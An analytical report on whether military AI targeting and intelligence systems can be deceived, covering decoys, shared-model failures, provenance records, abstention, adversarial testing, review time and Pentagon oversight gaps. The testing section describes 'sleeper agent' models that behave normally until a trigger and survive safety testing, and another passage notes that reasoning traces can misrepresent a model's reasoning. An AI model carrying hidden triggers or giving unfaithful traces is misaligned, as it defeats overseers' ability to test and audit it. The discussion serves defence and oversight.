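
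In *Military Deception*, Geist and Blumenthal (2019) argued in the deceiver's favor and asked whether deception would be AI's "killer app". Geist developed the argument in a book, *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023). According to Karadeniz's (2025) review of the book, Geist holds that total awareness of a battlefield is unreachable because reasoning under uncertainty has limits that better technology doesn't remove. The book also introduces "fog-of-war machines", which are whole systems of deception that combine methods such as AI-generated fakes, false signals and radar deception.

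Better fusion may not help against decoys. If an army hides 2 real launchers among 18 decoys that no available sensor can tell apart from them, a perfect fusion program will give each of the 20 objects a 10% chance of being real. Those estimates are perfectly calibrated, but the commander still doesn't know where to aim, even though the deceiver hasn't made anyone believe anything false. *More Data Is Not the Answer*, the title of Lin's (2025) review of Geist's book, is right about this case unless the new data comes from a sensor that can tell launchers from decoys.

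Critics of military AI also argue that software is more predictable than a human staff when an enemy tries to deceive it. Whitty (2022), a US Marine officer, warns in the article *The Battle with Data* that AI is fragile when someone taints its data and that it may become predictable. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, also describe an "algorithmic monoculture", in which commanders who share a model lose the variety of thinking that would let some of them notice what the model misses.

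Suppose any one lie has a 20% chance of fooling a given system. An adversary who has a copy of the system and privately tests ten unrelated lies on it has an 89% chance of finding at least one that works. Now suppose ten headquarters receive an untested lie. If each has its own staff, with an independent 20% chance of being fooled, the chance that all ten believe the lie is about one in 10 million, and somebody will almost certainly object. If all ten use the same software on the same reports, that chance is 20%, even though the average number of headquarters fooled is two in both cases.

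However, the adversary may not have the right copy, because a military system adds its own software and secret data to any commercial model inside it. An army can also correct every copy with one update, which is much faster than retraining ten staffs, but only if somebody notices that the system was fooled.

Neither the optimists nor the pessimists have measured how many resources a deception takes and how often it succeeds against a staff with AI and a staff without it, which is the most important comparison. The optimists' best evidence is RAID, which did better than a human staff against live deceivers, though those deceivers didn't know when they were facing software. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco's comparison of 20 people using Maven with the 2,000 who once did the same targeting work measures labour and has no bearing on deception. The pessimists have a sound argument about the limits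 of inference and support from experiments such as MISBELIEF, although the language models in MISBELIEF had no true reports to compare with the false ones.

Whether military AI becomes harder or easier to deceive probably depends on the kind of report it reads. More sensors make physical decoys more expensive to build and place, while language models make false text almost free to produce. War on the Rocks published a warning that AI agents are flooding social media and online news with synthetic content, along with a proposal that the US military use its own AI agents to sift it. If this is right, a system that reads radar and thermal images may become harder to fool while one that reads social media becomes easier to fool.

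### Recording where reports come from

Analysts have proposed many safeguards, but researchers have tested few of them in warlike conditions. A record of each report's source and date, and of who has changed it since, would help against several failures. For the strike at Minab, such a record could have shown reviewers how old their images were. In the case of the Chinese ship, it could have shown readers that a chatbot had drawn the conclusion.

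Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), recommend that systems keep logs and readable traces of their reasoning so that others can audit the output. Logs are more dependable, because a language model's traces can misrepresent how it reached its output. They partly account for this by suggesting that the Pentagon buy only systems whose traces are faithful and whose makers state the limits on how well the systems can be interpreted. Verifying that a trace is faithful remains an open research problem.

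Even a perfect record of a report's origin and handling can't show that the report is true. A digital signature can prove that footage came from a certain drone and that nobody has altered it, but the drone may have filmed a plywood decoy. Nobody has published a test of such records in a military system. *What Counts as Evidence?* offers indirect support for using them, since most of the models it tested largely discounted copies when the text stated which messages came from the same observation.

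Records of origin also help prevent double counting, because they make it possible to check whether sources are independent. A program that counted web addresses would treat the Pravda network's sites as separate sources. It could look instead for shared owners or identical wording, but a language model can reword an article a hundred times for very little money. A crude check can also discard useful evidence. Two recent models, told to count each source once, ignored reports whose errors were independent. Researchers have tested such instructions only on constructed cases, where they knew which errors were linked.

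### Showing conflicts and declining to answer

A system that displays contradictory reports protects the commander from a summary that gives one version without mentioning the conflict. Software can find such conflicts fairly well. In the *ConflictScore* experiments, showing them to a language model raised its accuracy slightly. No one has tested whether commanders decide better when they see the conflicts.

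This safeguard has two weaknesses against a deliberate opponent. A good deception is consistent, so there may be no conflict to display. An opponent can also create conflicts. If a planted denial accompanies every true report of a launcher, an operator who has already dismissed fifty warnings will probably dismiss the next. The warnings need to show each source's track record, so that a denial from an unknown account doesn't appear as credible as a report from a reliable observer.

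Letting the system give no answer addresses a different failure. The radar recognisers and medical models in earlier experiments had to choose from a fixed list, so they answered even when no answer was justified. For some questions, "unknown" is the most accurate output available. CSET's *AI for Military Decision Making* (2025) warns that nobody can fully eliminate the uncertainty in a question such as what the enemy will do, and that users must understand that certainty is an impossible goal.

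The option is useful only if the system takes it at the right times. Most of the open models that Schuster and colleagues tested seldom favoured it, even when the evidence was evenly balanced. A rule that withholds every answer below 80% confidence would also have failed to stop the US Air Force's "confidently wrong" target recogniser, if its confidence really was 90%. Training can lower a model's confidence when its sources conflict, but so far this has been shown only on encyclopaedic questions, not on intelligence.

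An adversary can also gain by making a system withhold answers, even when withholding them is correct. Suppose a system normally withholds an answer on 20 of every 100 objects and leaves them to analysts. If an adversary creates enough doubt to raise this to 80, the analysts have four times as many objects to assess in the middle of a battle.

### Testing against people who want it to fail

RAID's wargames are the best published example of a test against live deceivers, and they ended in 2006, before today's language models existed.

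Current proposals come close to including such a test. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want more money for testing now, without waiting for the standard assessment framework that Congress ordered in the defence act for 2026. They also propose simulated "military ranges" that put systems under realistic pressure. The ranges, however, are meant to show whether a system departs from its operators' intentions. For attacks by an adversary, their memo recommends automated tools that find and fix weaknesses. Automated attacks are cheap and repeatable, but they tend to cover only the kinds of trick that their designers thought of. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco recommend evaluation teams at the American combatant commands, which would at least put the testers near the people who know how an enemy behaves.

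A test of this kind would need many games and deceivers who have had time to work with the software. A system that nobody fools in 30 games could still have a 10% failure rate, because a system with that rate has about a 4% chance of getting through 30 games without a failure. Some attacks could also escape testing. Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe "sleeper agents", models that someone has tampered with so that they behave normally until a particular condition appears. Research suggests that the hidden behaviour can survive standard safety measures, including testers' attempts to provoke it.

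### Time for people to check

Rosen and Anderson-Samways would also require operators to review each AI-generated target carefully at every stage of targeting, and one named person to be accountable for each engagement. They want to prevent operators from approving whatever appears on the screen.

Meeting the requirement takes a lot of labour. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran. A cell of 20 people, each working 12 hours, has 240 working hours in a day, or about 14 minutes for each of 1,000 targets if the cell does nothing else. A cell of 2,000 would have 24 working hours for each target. No armed force is likely to assign that many people, but saving labour by assigning fewer leaves less time to check each target.

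Nobody has measured how many deceptions extra time would catch. An analyst who looks at a plywood launcher for 14 minutes instead of 20 seconds may only grow more certain that it is real. Time helps if the analyst can use it to check a source the deceiver doesn't control, such as a second flight with another sensor or a phone call to someone in the village.

Official priorities favour speed over checking. According to The Decoder, the main measure in a new US Navy strategy is "Mean Time to Effect", the time from capturing new data to a concrete military response. Every check lengthens that time, so a unit that checks carefully will score worse than one that doesn't, unless the Navy also counts mistakes. The strategy adopts the Pentagon's wider position that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment" in the systems. That may be true in some battles, such as defending a ship against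 incoming missiles, but it is much less obviously true of attacking a building that has stood in the same place for years.

### What the Pentagon requires of itself

Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that the Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but not the software that recommends targets to a person. They want the Pentagon to extend the directive and to give decision-support systems the legal review it gives new weapons. Blanchard and Bruun find the same gap in international talks. They set out three options for governments: include these systems in the existing talks on autonomous weapons, start a separate process, or take no specific approach. They recommend that governments consider whether a separate process is needed and fund research in the meantime.

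What the Pentagon does have is a 2021 memo with six tenets of responsible AI, which stress oversight, verification and real-time monitoring. In October 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported on how the department applies them. The GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counts 378 uses of AI across the department as of February. The auditors surveyed officials from ten of these, including some that recognise targets automatically. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) summarises the answers:

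- six officials said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations
- four said the system's requirements weren't aligned with the tenets
- three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment

Ten cases out of 378 are too few to give a reliable rate for the department, and some of the projects were at an early stage. Most of the projects had taken at least first steps towards the tenets. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, stressed that the tenets come from a memo, not a binding instruction.

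The office that is supposed to help such projects had filled only three of its ten authorised posts in February. According to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026), 29 of the 64 efforts in the Pentagon's plan for responsible AI were incomplete in April. The council where parts of the department share solutions did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and officials from four of those parts told the GAO they had problems during that time that more collaboration could have eased. During the review, officials said they were unlikely to fill the vacant posts while the office was being reorganised. The GAO still recommended action on staffing and a formal charter for the council, and the Pentagon agreed with the recommendations, according to KJZZ.

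None of these figures measures how easily an adversary could fool an American system, and an office's staffing level doesn't show whether the systems it oversees are sound. The answers about monitoring are the most relevant to deception, because a decoy or a planted document does its damage after deployment, when the tests are over. The first sign may be a slow rise in the number of targets that turn out to be empty, which people will notice only if someone is counting them.
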